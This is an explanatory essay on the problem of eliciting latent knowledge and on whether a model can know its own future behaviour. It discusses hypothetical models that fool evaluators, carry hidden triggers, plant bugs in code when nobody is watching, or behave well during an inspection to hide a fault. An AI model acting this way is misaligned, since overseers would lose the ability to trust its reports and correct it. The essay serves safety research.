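# Can Eliciting Latent Knowledge Reveal How a Model Would Behave in New Conditions?

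## The problem of eliciting latent knowledge and the facts it leaves out

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the open problem in AI safety research of training a machine-learning model to report what it knows, including things that the people asking cannot check. Latent knowledge here means whatever a model knows but does not necessarily state. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its usual form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works mostly on the theory of making AI systems do what people intend. When ARC announced the work, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

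The standard examples of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) concern facts about the world outside the model, such as where an object is or whether a camera works. People who deploy an AI system also want to know how it would act in new conditions. It is much less clear whether a model knows this about itself, and ELK by definition covers only what the model knows.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators, such as locks and motors, that protects a diamond. A human can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might take, and predicts the footage that the camera will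 show afterwards. Humans judge whether the outcomes in samples of predicted footage look good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. A search procedure then searches through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage scores well.

The score depends only on the footage, so a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera scores as well as one that keeps the diamond safe. Reading the plan does not help much, because the best plans may be far too complicated for a human to follow.

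"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats installing more cameras as a sensible but limited measure, and seeks a method that would hold in the worst case. It also describes as undesirable a future in which people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own vault.

Christiano and colleagues propose an alternative that uses information already inside the predictor. Suppose a thief rigs the camera to keep showing a diamond after the diamond is gone. To predict that footage correctly through a long and complicated sequence of events, the predictor has to take the rigging into account somehow, so the model contains that information even though it outputs only pictures. They would extract it with a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor. The reporter shares the computation that works out what is going on and answers questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still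 on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the humans reject the plan, without needing to understand how the trick would have worked.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The only reliable data for training the reporter come from situations that humans understand. The obvious plan is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy and easy to see, and train the reporter on questions about those situations. The hope is that the reporter will keep answering honestly when the situations get harder.

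To show how this could fail, the authors assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with probabilities attached and arrows marking which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have variables for what is at every point in space. The human's net has a single variable for the diamond, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

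The desired reporter is a direct translator, which reads the predictor's variables, finds the points where the diamond is, and converts them into the matching human category. But training might instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the footage and the action sequence to predict what a human who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
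|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond stays, camera works | "Yes, it is there" | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft in plain view | "No, it is gone" | "No" | "No" |
| Hidden theft, camera shows a fake | None, since humans cannot tell | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give the same answers on the first two rows, so they get the same training score and the data doesn't favour the honest one. They give different answers on the third row, the case people built the reporter for. Labelling errors make the problem worse, because when a human labeller was fooled, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores higher than the direct translator.

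Christiano and colleagues tested a series of repairs by having a "builder" propose a training method and a "breaker" look for a case that defeats it. One proposal was to have a human operator tamper with the vault on purpose and then label the result, since the operator knows what happened. The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a better-informed human. Another was to use AI assistants to widen human understanding, and the breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a human with assistants. Penalising complicated reporters stops working once the predictor is so large that translating it takes a more complicated reporter than imitating a person does. They had more hope for penalties on computation time, though they found counterexamples there too.

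Five years later, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) recast ELK in the mathematics of causal diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They considered an evaluator who never errs during training but would err in some situation outside it. They proved that if the training method has no preference among agents that perform perfectly in training, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator instead makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent ends up simulating the evaluator. The proof applies to training that depends only on what the agent does, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the model.

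### Why ignorance never counts as failure

All of this concerns a model that has the information but does not report it. The formal statement of ELK rules out only that failure.

Christiano and colleagues begin with an ordinary model and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its job. A solution must supply a modified model that can answer a question Q after doing the original job, along with a way to train it using a similar amount of computation. The modified model must run about as fast as the original and do the job about as well. Most importantly, its answer A must not be one that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than some other answer A′.

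The quotation marks around "know" are the authors' own. They had no formal definition of knowledge and offered seven informal signs by which to recognise a clear case. The logic of the condition does not depend on the details, though. The model fails on Q only if

- it gives the answer A, and
- there is some A′ that it unambiguously knows to be better than A.

Suppose the reporter is asked about a fact on which the model has no information, such as whether the vault's architect has a sister, when nothing in the training data bears on it. If the reporter answers "yes", a critic can count this as a failure only by showing that the model knew "no" to be the better answer. The model has no information that favours "no", so "yes" passes. "No" passes for the same reason. The argument does not depend on the subject of the question or on which answer is true, so it holds for every fact the model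 is ignorant of and every answer the reporter might give. A reporter that tossed a coin on all such questions would meet the condition.

The later formalism gives the same result by a shorter route. Friedl and colleagues call an answer y honest if the agent, given what it has observed, considers y at least as probable as every other possible value:

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations), for every ŷ

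Here Pr stands for the agent's own probabilities, which may be badly wrong. If the agent has no evidence and spreads its belief evenly over n possible values, each value gets probability 1/n. The inequality then holds for all of them, so every answer is honest.

Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. On the one occasion when the linesmen are wrong, the referee repeats their call and is honest but mistaken. Another referee wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their correct report and gives the wrong decision, but he is also being honest. Friedl and colleagues remark that an agent can always be honest, even though it may be too much to ask it to be truthful.

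The argument is weaker if "I don't know" is an allowed answer. A model with no evidence about the architect's family might have excellent evidence of its own ignorance. It could then know that "I don't know" is a better answer than a confident "yes", which would make the "yes" a failure after all. This case cannot arise in the formalism of Friedl and colleagues, where every answer names a value, but it can arise for an actual language model. However, it depends on the model knowing the limits of its own knowledge, which is a fact about the model and not about the vault.

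ELK leaves these facts out deliberately. Nobody can train a model to report information it does not have, and a definition that counted ignorance as failure would fail to distinguish a dishonest reporter from a poorly informed one. In the game of builder and breaker, the breaker wins only by showing that the model understood the question, gave a plainly wrong answer, and knew it was wrong.

### Narrow elicitation

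Christiano and colleagues also limit what the model has to report, even when it knows more. They aim for what they call narrow elicitation, which covers only questions that already mean something to the human and whose right answers would be clear to anyone who understood what was happening. The model need not teach people new concepts. If humans have no concept of an event's true cause, the model may answer "randomness" or "it just happened by chance", meaning everything that the human's own picture of the world treats as noise.

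They give two cases to show when a model may leave out the real cause of an event. In the first, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he replies "7". Unknown to anyone, tiny machines in his brain nudged a neuron and produced the 7. Asked why Bob picked 7, the model may answer "randomness", since a human never expected any further explanation. In the second, Alice asks for the capital of France, and Bob replies "Paris". This time the human does expect an explanation, which is that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts and moved his neurons to produce the word, the answer "because he learned it in school" is plainly wrong and counts as a failure.

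The authors settle for this limited goal because they think people can postpone the hard questions about what they want, as long as AI systems keep them safe in the meantime. Whether people are safe can be asked in familiar terms, such as whether they are alive and healthy, and if the answer ever becomes unclear, something has already gone wrong.

A narrow reporter cannot tell background noise from a clever plan that works for reasons humans do not grasp. The authors acknowledge this, and hoped to deal with subtle manipulation separately, by comparing many possible futures that look equally good beforehand and distrusting the odd one out. The same limitation applies to behaviour. Suppose a feature of the input that no human has a concept for triggers an unusual action in a model. "It happened by chance" might then be an acceptable account of the cause, even from a model that had fully worked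 out the cause. But it would not be an acceptable answer to the simpler question of whether the action will occur, if the model knows.

### From the diamond to the model's own behaviour

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond deliberately because they wanted questions about objective properties of the outside world, as opposed to claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". People understand what it means for a camera to show something other than the room in front of it. The researchers thought that if humans had a truthful answer about whether this was happening, they would not need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state.

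Behaviour still matters in the authors' larger plan, where a solution to ELK helps people define a good training signal and a further model learns from that signal. They warned that this further model might behave well throughout training and catastrophically once in use. They expected the techniques behind an ELK solution to help with this problem too, because both problems require a way to favour an honest model over another that scores the same. They also noted that the statement of ELK applies almost word for word to systems that act in the world, so long as the system has picked up knowledge that helps it do well in training. People can therefore ask an agent ELK-style questions, but it remains open whether the agent has knowledge of its own future behaviour.

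A simple spam filter can introduce a few terms that make this easier to discuss. Suppose the filter gives each word a score: 3 for "prize", 2 for "free", and 0 for nearly everything else. These scores are its weights, numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every email. When an email contains the words "free prize", the filter adds 2 and 3 to get 5, then turns that total into a probability of blocking the email, say 73 percent. The total of 5 is an activation, a number that the filter computes while processing an email and that can differ from one email to the next.

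The filter's policy is the complete rule that assigns each possible email a probability of being blocked. A large language model has billions of weights, and its policy, in the same sense, assigns a probability to each possible continuation of any text. A disposition is a fact about what the policy would do under some condition, whether or not that condition ever occurs. For example, if the user's bank wrote to announce a free prize draw, the filter would block the message with a probability of 73 percent. The weights already determine that probability, even if the bank never writes. But no number in the filter represents "what happens to messages from the bank", and no activation relates to such a message until one arrives.

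So when someone asks a model "What would you do if X happened?", is that a question about something the model knows?

In the vault example, there was reason to think that the predictor had information about the tampering, because it could not have predicted the footage otherwise. It is harder to find a similar reason to think that a model carries information about its own response to an event it has never encountered. There may sometimes be one, since a system that plans several moves ahead, for instance, can use forecasts of its own later moves. If a model carries information about a disposition and can use it for something besides carrying out the behaviour, the disposition is represented, and an honest reporter has something to report. If the model carries no such information, a reporter could answer "I would refuse" when the model would in fact comply, and still meet the success condition.

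The formalism used by Friedl and colleagues has the same gap. They draw on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that, under certain conditions on the task, an agent that performs well enough across every shift in its environment must have learned an accurate causal model of that environment. This is a good reason to think that capable systems know a lot about the world. But the theorem concerns chance variables, which describe the agent's surroundings. The agent's decisions are another type of variable, and its policy enters the diagram separately. The formalism also restricts questions to the value of some variable in the environment, so a question about what the agent would do in other circumstances does not fit into it as it stands. Friedl and colleagues also ask what an honest answer would be when a question refers to a variable that has no counterpart in the agent's picture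 of the world.

### ELK in 2026

ELK remains unsolved. ARC ran a competition in the two months after the report came out, received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in prizes and honourable mentions. In 2026 Friedl and colleagues stated the problem more precisely and proved that it is difficult, but did not solve it.

Some researchers are still working on training. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach to each training example a description of the evaluator whose feedback it reflects, including the evaluator's weaknesses. After training, they give the model a description of a better evaluator than any in the training data, hoping it has a latent idea of what such an evaluator would want. In one test, they trained a small language model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked for unbiased writing. The share of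 even-handed responses was 64.8 percent, against 49.8 percent for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model had scored 82.0 percent before any slanted training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the loss. In another test, the model had to judge sums while the training reward favoured agreement with the user's wrong answers. The rate at which it approved wrong sums fell from 47.9 to 21.6 percent on average, though the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. These small-scale results are encouraging, but they measure whether a model behaves better under a new description, not whether it will reveal a fact that nobody can check.

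ARC itself has moved towards predicting behaviour. Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead the organisation, explains in *Returning to ARC* that it now looks for mechanistic explanations, meaning accounts of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour in training. ARC wants to use these to predict how the model will act elsewhere, and then to build a better training signal from the predictions. For now, he says, the only way to learn how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated mathematics problems is to run it and count. He gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

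Much of ARC's recent technical work grew out of what it calls the Matching Sampling Principle. According to *ARC's research agenda*, an outside summary, the principle is that a method should estimate a property of a model from its parameters and an explanation of its structure, without running any inputs through it, at least as efficiently as one could by running the model on samples. Michael Winer of ARC adds the working rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Such an estimate would derive behaviour directly from the weights, so it would not depend on the model containing any knowledge about itself.

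## The difference between having a policy and knowing it

Every model has dispositions, but it may not know about any of them. We can see the difference even in a policy small enough to check by hand.

### A policy with one trigger

Suppose a small network handles refund requests for a shop. It has two inputs. The input a is 1 if the amount is large and 0 if it is small, and b is 1 if the request arrives at a weekend and 0 if it arrives on a weekday. The network computes

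s = 2a + 3b − 4

and checks the request properly unless s is above 0, in which case it misbehaves and pays out without checking anything. The numbers 2, 3 and −4 are its weights, and s is an activation. Only four situations can arise.

| Request | a | b | s | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, weekday | 0 | 0 | −4 | Checks |
| Large, weekday | 1 | 0 | −2 | Checks |
| Small, weekend | 0 | 1 | −1 | Checks |
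| Large, weekend | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pays without checking |

The network misbehaves only when it receives a large request at a weekend. Staff who tested it only on weekdays or only with small amounts would never see this.

Suppose a large request comes in on a Tuesday. The network multiplies 2 by 1 and 3 by 0, adds the products, subtracts 4 and gets −2. The information about what it would do on a Saturday is missing from this computation, not just hard to find. A second network, with the weight 1 in place of 3, so that s = 2a + b − 4, shows why. On the same Tuesday request it computes the same products, 2 and 0, and the same total, −2, but on a large weekend request it gets −1 and does its job. Neither a person nor another component of the system could therefore identify the faulty network from Tuesday's activations alone.

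The weights do differ, and anyone who reads them can calculate that 2 + 3 − 4 = 1. An observer can also find the fault without seeing the weights or setting off the trigger. Because the formula adds separate contributions, the value for a large weekend request must equal the sum of the two middle rows of the table minus the first row, which is −2 − 1 + 4 = 1. But this observer has to know that the formula is a plain sum, remember three runs and do arithmetic that the network never does. The network also doesn't contain the number one quarter, which is the fraction of situations in which it misbehaves.

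### Four cases

In the current network, the disposition exists only as the rule the network follows. The formula determines what happens to large weekend requests, and no other part of the system contains information about this.

Suppose instead that engineers notice the fault and record it in a table that other parts of the system read. A scheduler uses the entry to hold large weekend requests until Monday, and a help page shows it to staff. The system now stores a usable fact about its own behaviour. A language model could learn such a fact if its developers trained it further on a report about its faults.

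A different upgrade would let the system run its formula on a pretend request, without paying anyone, instead of adding a table. If somebody asks about large weekend requests, the system tries a = 1 and b = 1, gets 1, and answers that it would pay without checking. The answer doesn't exist until the system works it out in response to the question. A language model might do something similar by going through the early steps of producing a response and then describing that response instead of giving it.

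Sometimes the behaviour is not yet fixed. Suppose the shop plans to retrain the network next month, which may or may not change the 3 to a 1. The present weights do not determine whether the system will mishandle large weekend requests then. They also do not determine what it will do with the next request, since that depends on what the customer sends. Even a reporter with perfect access to the network could not find these answers, because the network does not contain them.

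A system can clearly know a fact it has stored, but not an outcome that nothing has settled yet. The line between working something out and merely following a rule is harder to draw. Philosophers have argued for decades over a very similar question about people, who also behave in regular ways they could not describe.

### Following a rule without knowing a fact

*Knowing How and Knowing That* (Ryle, 1945) argues, against a long philosophical tradition, that being able to do something is different from knowing facts about it. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent might memorise and recite them all and still play badly. People can also have a skill without knowing its principles, as they argued validly long before Aristotle wrote down any principles of logic. A good reasoner applies such principles without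 thinking about them.

The formula in the refund network is a rail of this sort. Ryle would have objected to saying that the network "implicitly" knows that it mishandles large weekend requests. He called it a shuffle, or evasion, to say that a skilled player implicitly knows maxims he has never formulated and might not recognise if he heard them. In Ryle's view, people say this only because they have already assumed that every ability must rest on knowledge of facts.

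Ryle also distinguishes knowing how to behave from knowing how to give advice about behaviour. An adviser must be able to abstract, put things into words and impress the listener, and someone who behaves well may lack all three abilities. Some people also give good advice and don't follow it. Ryle admits that he often persuaded himself to smoke less while filling and lighting his pipe. A model that describes its own conduct is doing something closer to advising than to behaving, so it could follow its policy perfectly but describe it badly, or describe it accurately and then do something else.

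Ryle would probably not have said that the refund network had even know-how. He kept that term for intelligent performance, in which the performer learns to notice and correct mistakes, and he contrasted it with drilling a circus seal to do tricks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) notes that some later philosophers, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, have tried to show that know-how is a kind of factual knowledge. Even if they are right, know-how would not give a model knowledge of its dispositions. Someone may know how to ride a bicycle without knowing whether they would cycle to work in the snow.

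### Two definitions that do not work

The simplest definition, that a model knows whatever its weights determine, implies that every model has perfect knowledge of every response it could give. The refund network would know about its trigger, because its weights determine how it responds to it. A network with 300 yes-or-no inputs would know its response to each of 2^300 possible inputs, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

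Suppose a program accepts two whole numbers only if both are greater than 1 and their product is N, a 600-digit number made by multiplying two primes. The program's code determines which pair it would accept, so on this definition the program knows the prime factors of N. Yet a person who had the program would still have to do all the work of factoring N to find them.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker holds that the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so his view seems to imply that anyone who believes that 1 + 1 = 2 also believes that the cosine of 0 is 1. Stalnaker tries to avoid this by treating mathematical beliefs as beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

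The definition would be useless for ELK, because any wrong answer about a model's dispositions would count as a failure to report what the model knows.

The opposite definition is that a model knows only what is active in it now. This fits the Tuesday request well, since nothing about Saturday was active then. But a language model in the middle of a cake recipe may well have no activations related to France, and it still answers "Paris" if the user interrupts to ask for the capital of France. It would be odd to say that it didn't know this while it was writing about flour. The same is true of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous but seldom has the thought in mind. Philosophers call his belief occurrent when he has it in mind and dispositional the rest of the time.

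We could repair this by counting whatever would become active under the right conditions, but we would then have to distinguish between asking a system about a condition and putting the system in that condition. Otherwise the refund network would qualify again, because a large weekend request would make s = 1 active. Harry's opinion of plaid ties comes up when someone asks him about ties, when he is choosing a present and when a colleague walks past wearing one, but s = 1 comes up only when the network is already about to pay out.

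Having a policy and knowing it are harder to tell apart in a language model, because a question about a condition usually describes that condition. If the trigger is a particular phrase, asking "What would you do if a user wrote this phrase?" puts the phrase into the input. The model might then simply misbehave, which would reveal the disposition without showing that the model had known about it.

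### Stored beliefs and beliefs that form on the spot

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi distinguishes a dispositional belief, which a person already holds even while thinking about something else, from a disposition to believe, which is only a readiness to form a belief once the question comes up. Most people have never considered whether a giraffe would fit in a lift, but they would form an opinion immediately if asked. On Audi's view, they need not have held that opinion beforehand.

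Others count more things as beliefs. Someone who has learned that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and nobody stores all of those beliefs separately. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they explicitly believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that swiftness is a matter of degree, so Dennett's suggestion gives no sharp boundary between what someone believes and what they could merely figure out.

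Who is right about the word "believe" matters little for a model's self-knowledge. If a system can run a pretend request and report the result, it can answer honestly whether or not the answer existed beforehand. It matters more whether the system has anything to derive the answer from. Dennett also distinguishes three ways a system can hold information. The information is explicit if some actual item in the system stands for it, implicit if it follows from what is explicit, and tacit if it is only built into the way the system works.

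One of Dennett's examples is a chess program with many specific strategies that together almost always lead it to try to bring its queen out early. No line of the program contains an instruction to do this, and one can't be quickly derived from the instructions it has. An opponent could notice the habit and exploit it, but the program can't notice it or use it to set a trap for someone who expects the queen.

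An engineer with a printout of the refund network's weights has explicit premises from which the trigger follows by simple arithmetic, so the trigger is implicit for the engineer. It is only tacit for the network, which multiplies inputs by the weights but doesn't read them or draw conclusions from them.

### Information with more than one use

A better definition, which falls between the two that failed, is that a model knows about a disposition only if it represents the disposition in a way that lets it use the information for more than producing the behaviour. The clearest source of this idea is an argument by the philosopher Gareth Evans, which Wright (1986) sets out and develops in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*

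A rat that gets sick after eating a certain food will avoid that food in future, but Evans warns against taking seriously the claim that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief can avoid the food too, but can also keep it away from their family, feed it to an enemy, or take tiny daily doses to build up a tolerance, depending on what else they believe and want. The rat's supposed belief can only lead it to avoid the food, so the word "belief" adds nothing to the statement that the food made the rat ill and it now avoids it. Wright says he might change his mind if the rat kept its young away from the food, carried some to a rival's feeding place and put some in the experimenter's tea. Talk of belief would then start to explain the rat's behavior.

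The refund network is in the same position as the rat, or a worse one, because all it can do is pay refunds. A system that knew about the trigger could also warn the shop, pass weekend requests to a colleague, predict that a copy of itself would make the same mistake, or behave well during a weekend inspection to hide the fault.

Several other accounts also connect belief or knowledge to reasoning. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, distinguishes beliefs from states that merely help to cause them. He argues that beliefs are accessible to consciousness and combine with one another in inference, while the other states lack both features. Whether AI models are conscious is disputed, but researchers can look for inferential connections without settling that question. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Belief* describes beliefs as guides to action that also serve as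 fixed points in reasoning. Ryle, though hostile to "implicit" knowledge, thought that factual knowledge had to be usable. Suppose someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley from a memorised list. If they learn how far Nettlebed is from Henley and still can't say how far Nettlebed is from Oxford, then according to Ryle they no longer really know the distance from Oxford to Henley. He calls this the difference between museum-possession and workshop-possession of knowledge.

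Some philosophers identify belief with a pattern of behaviour and don't care what goes on inside, but even they usually have in mind a much broader pattern than the refund network's single fixed response to a single input. They ask what people would say about an alien with unknown insides who settled in the United States and became a competent tax lawyer. It seems natural to say that he believes tax returns are due in April, whether or not anyone finds a representation of the date in his head. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010), which favours this approach, borrows Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The belief shows itself in what the skater tells other people and which of their remarks the skater accepts or disputes, among much else.

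The criterion also fits ELK's success condition. To know that one answer is better than another, a model must have information that could favour the better one. Choosing between answers to a question about a behaviour is already a different activity from carrying out that behaviour.

### What would count as evidence

Evans suggests a way to study the states behind a behaviour. He imagines a language with ten names and ten predicates, which can form 100 sentences. A speaker might have a separate response to each sentence, or 20 underlying states, one for each word, so that each sentence involves two states and each state is involved in ten sentences. The speaker's answers could be the same either way. But with 20 states, a learner who knew the words would understand new combinations at once, and an injury that destroyed the state for one name would tend to remove the speaker's understanding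 of all ten sentences containing that name.

Researchers can look for similar patterns in a neural network by disabling parts of it and seeing which abilities disappear together. But finding such a pattern would not be enough to show that the model knows its own policy. Evans himself did not think the 20 states were beliefs, because all they do is help the speaker work out what sentences mean. Most English speakers say "a big red car" rather than "a red big car" without ever having noticed that they follow a rule about adjective order. Similarly, if researchers found a single internal feature behind a model's flattery in thousands of conversations, they would have learned how the model produces flattery. To show that the model has information about being a flatterer, they would need to find that the same feature, or something connected to it, also affects other things, such as the model's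 forecasts of what a copy of itself would say.

Wright is sceptical even of Evans's more modest proposal. He asks why anyone should describe the 20 states with a theory of what the words mean, when a list of the 100 responses plus a claim about their shared causes would fit the evidence just as well. The same question is worth asking of anyone who attributes self-knowledge to a network, because if a description of causes accounts for everything the network does, the word "knows" adds nothing to the explanation.

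### Objections to the criterion

John Campbell objected to Evans that some real knowledge has very few uses. A person who knows the plot of *Bleak House* may never do anything with it. Wright replies that the test is whether the person's behaviour would change along with their other beliefs and desires. A reader of *Bleak House* can tell a friend the ending, keep quiet to avoid spoiling it, or lie about it in a quiz. Wright's reply seems right, and it makes the criterion less demanding than it first appears. A model can meet it without ever having warned anyone about its trigger or planned around it, as long as it could do so if it had a reason.

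Canned answers are still a problem. Engineers could give the refund network a second output that displays "I mishandle large weekend requests" whenever someone presses a button. Strictly speaking, the system would then use the information for something besides paying out, but the information looks like a museum piece in Ryle's sense. If the engineers later repaired the weights, the display would still show the old message. One could require more uses, or require that the information change when the behaviour does, but no particular number of uses is obviously right. Fred Dretske faced the same difficulty with marine bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down towards water with less oxygen. He denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, but he thought that how much more an organism would need was mostly a question of terminology.

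The SmartVault is a harder case. If its predictor uses information about a tampered camera only to predict footage, the criterion might seem to imply that the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. That would be a serious failure in a definition meant to help with ELK. The way Christiano and colleagues set up the example probably resolves the problem.

In the Bayes net, a robber's interference is one variable among many, and the predictor combines it with whatever sequence of actions it is evaluating. The same information would affect its forecast whether the vault locked a door, moved the camera or cut the lights. This makes the predictor much more like the person who knows about the poison than like the rat.

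The wording "can use" also needs a limit. If engineers may add any component, they could add one that reads the weights and calculates the trigger, and the criterion would then imply that a model knows whatever its weights determine. The criterion must therefore count only uses that the model can make with the abilities it already has. A reporter that analysed the weights from outside might be very valuable, but it would be discovering the disposition rather than translating something the model knew.

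The length of the calculation matters for the same reason. ELK's limit on running time allows only a short derivation. A system that can test pretend requests could try all four in the refund example almost instantly. With 300 inputs, it could still say what it would do with any single request described to it, but it might have to check 2^300 requests to find out whether any of them would make it misbehave.

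## Whether future behaviour meets the tests for knowledge

Christiano and colleagues listed seven informal signs of knowledge to help the builder and the breaker decide whether a model knew better than it said. If a model gives a bad answer and all seven signs are present, the authors consider this strong evidence that the training method has failed.

They do not offer the signs as necessary conditions for knowledge, and they allow that a model could show all seven and still, intuitively, not know the better answer. For now they rely on human judgement, and they don't expect a formal definition until somebody solves the whole problem. But the signs do show why the stolen diamond is such a clear case, and some of them are missing when the question is about a model's own future behaviour.

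### A question about sabotage

Suppose a company trains a model to fix software bugs, and automatic tests and human reviewers check everything it submits during training. Someone then asks it, "Would you sabotage this task if nobody could notice?" and it answers no. In fact, its weights would lead it to plant a bug in the code if the logs were off and there were no reviewer. Nothing in its training resembled that situation, and it has no plan to sabotage the task.

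| Sign of knowledge | Hidden theft from the SmartVault | The sabotage question |
|---|---|---|
| The question is plainly about something in the real world | Yes | Roughly, after some rewording |
| The competing answers are very different | Yes | Yes |
| The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand | Yes | Only if the situation arises |
| The model understands how people talk about the subject | Yes | Yes |
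| The fact matters to the training loss | Yes | No |
| A feature of the computation tracks the fact, and this lowers the loss | Yes | Probably not |
| The same feature lowers the loss on this particular input | Yes | Probably not |

The word "sabotage" implies an intention, which the diamond example was meant to avoid. It would be better to ask how often the model's code would fail with the logs off compared with the logs on. That question is about what a computer would produce, although the situation may never happen. The answers are percentages, so the difference between them has to be large relative to the uncertainty. Zero and 40 percent would normally be far enough apart, while 1 and 2 percent might not be.

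A stolen diamond is missing whether or not anyone looks, but a disposition to sabotage has no effects until the right situation comes up, and under the question's assumptions nobody could notice them even then. Engineers can get around this by staging the situation with a hidden log, and the effects are then ordinary broken code. The model also has the language to describe sabotage. It can discuss sabotage in a spy novel and predict what a reviewer would say about a suspicious change, but it can do both without any information about itself.

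The main difficulty arises from the training loss. The vault's predictor can't forecast the footage well without accounting for a rigged camera, so missing this hidden fact would raise its loss.

For the coding model, write x for a task, y for the code it hands in and ℓ(x, y) for the loss on that task. The total loss is

L = Σ ℓ(x, y), summed over the training tasks.

The unobserved task, x*, is not one of the training tasks. A second model could submit exactly the same code on every training task but, unlike the first, do honest work on x*. Every term of L would be the same for both models, as would the best code for each training task. Training does shape what the model would do on x*, since every update changes the weights that determine its response. But although training causes this disposition, it does not favour models that carry information about it.

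Researchers would have to adapt the sign about a tracking feature before applying it to future behaviour. The vault's predictor sees many scenes, some with rigged cameras, so one of its activations can be high in those scenes and low in the others. But as long as the coding model's weights are fixed, its disposition towards x* is the same on every input, so no activation can correlate with it. Researchers could instead describe hundreds of unobserved situations to the model, find out separately in which ones it would misbehave, and look for an activation that is high only for the descriptions of those situations. They would then have to show that this activation helps the model do its job.

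The last sign of knowledge is that a model does well on a particular input because it has taken the fact in question into account. The vault's predictor shows this sign when it forecasts a fake picture of the diamond, since it gets the forecast right by taking the tampering into account. The coding model doesn't show it when repairing a billing program under review, because its score doesn't depend on considering what it would do unobserved.

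The model's "no" is false, then, but it isn't a clear failure to report something the model knows.

### The argument and its weak points

The reasoning applies to any disposition that a model has never had a use for. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model clearly knows a fact only if some feature of its computation tracks the fact and helps the model do its job.
2. Training produces such a feature only if tracking the fact lowers the training loss.
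3. How the model would act in a situation absent from training makes no difference to that loss.
4. Therefore the model does not clearly know how it would act in that situation.

The opening premise goes further than Christiano and colleagues do, since they deny that the signs are necessary. It has to rest on the idea that knowledge is information with more than one use. A feature could have more than one use without having lowered the loss, for example if it were a by-product of something else the model learned. Without any training pressure, such a feature is less likely but still possible.

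The premise about training is also too strong. A model can add 48,217 and 3,906 even if that sum never appeared in its training, because a general ability to add lowered the loss. It might also have a general ability to forecast what people and machines do, and apply this to itself. But a forecast based only on how such systems usually behave will be the same for the model and its honest twin, and wrong for one of them. The model therefore needs information that distinguishes it from the twin.

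The weights determine what the model would do on x* and are also the reason it does well in training, but they do not always provide the required sign. If the shop trained the refund network on every kind of request except large weekend ones, the faulty version, with a weight of 3 on weekends, and the sound one, with a weight of 1, would both do perfectly in training. The weight differs according to the disposition, but that difference does nothing to lower the loss, so the sign is absent.

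Another objection is that a model is part of the world it predicts. Language models learn from text that includes conversations with earlier models and articles about how those models misbehaved. Knowing how such models act helps a new model predict this text. But the text predates the new model's weights, so it describes only earlier models. It gives the new model some evidence about itself, but that evidence may be wrong.

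The objection is stronger when a model's own output becomes part of its training. An agent working through a long task keeps reading what it wrote earlier and has to deal with the results, so facts about its own habits can matter to its score. This undermines the third premise for habits that come up in training. The objection extends to a new situation only if what the model has learned about its habits also applies there.

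Planning is a more serious exception. Suppose the coding agent could spend one hour today writing a tool that would save it three hours next week, but only if it used the tool. If it would do so with probability p, the expected saving is 3p − 1 hours, which is a gain of 1.7 hours at p = 0.9 and a loss of 0.4 hours at p = 0.2. An agent rewarded for finishing the whole project quickly will therefore do better if it estimates p accurately, and p is a fact about its own later behaviour. The last three signs could all be present here.

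In an appendix on how an AI could act for people whose considered wishes it can't yet know, Christiano and colleagues describe a model that compares possible futures and may picture later copies of itself doing the same. People would have to ask it conditional questions, such as what someone would say next week if the AI took one action now and another later. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether this is a reasonable demand. They think it plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead must at least implicitly consider such questions.

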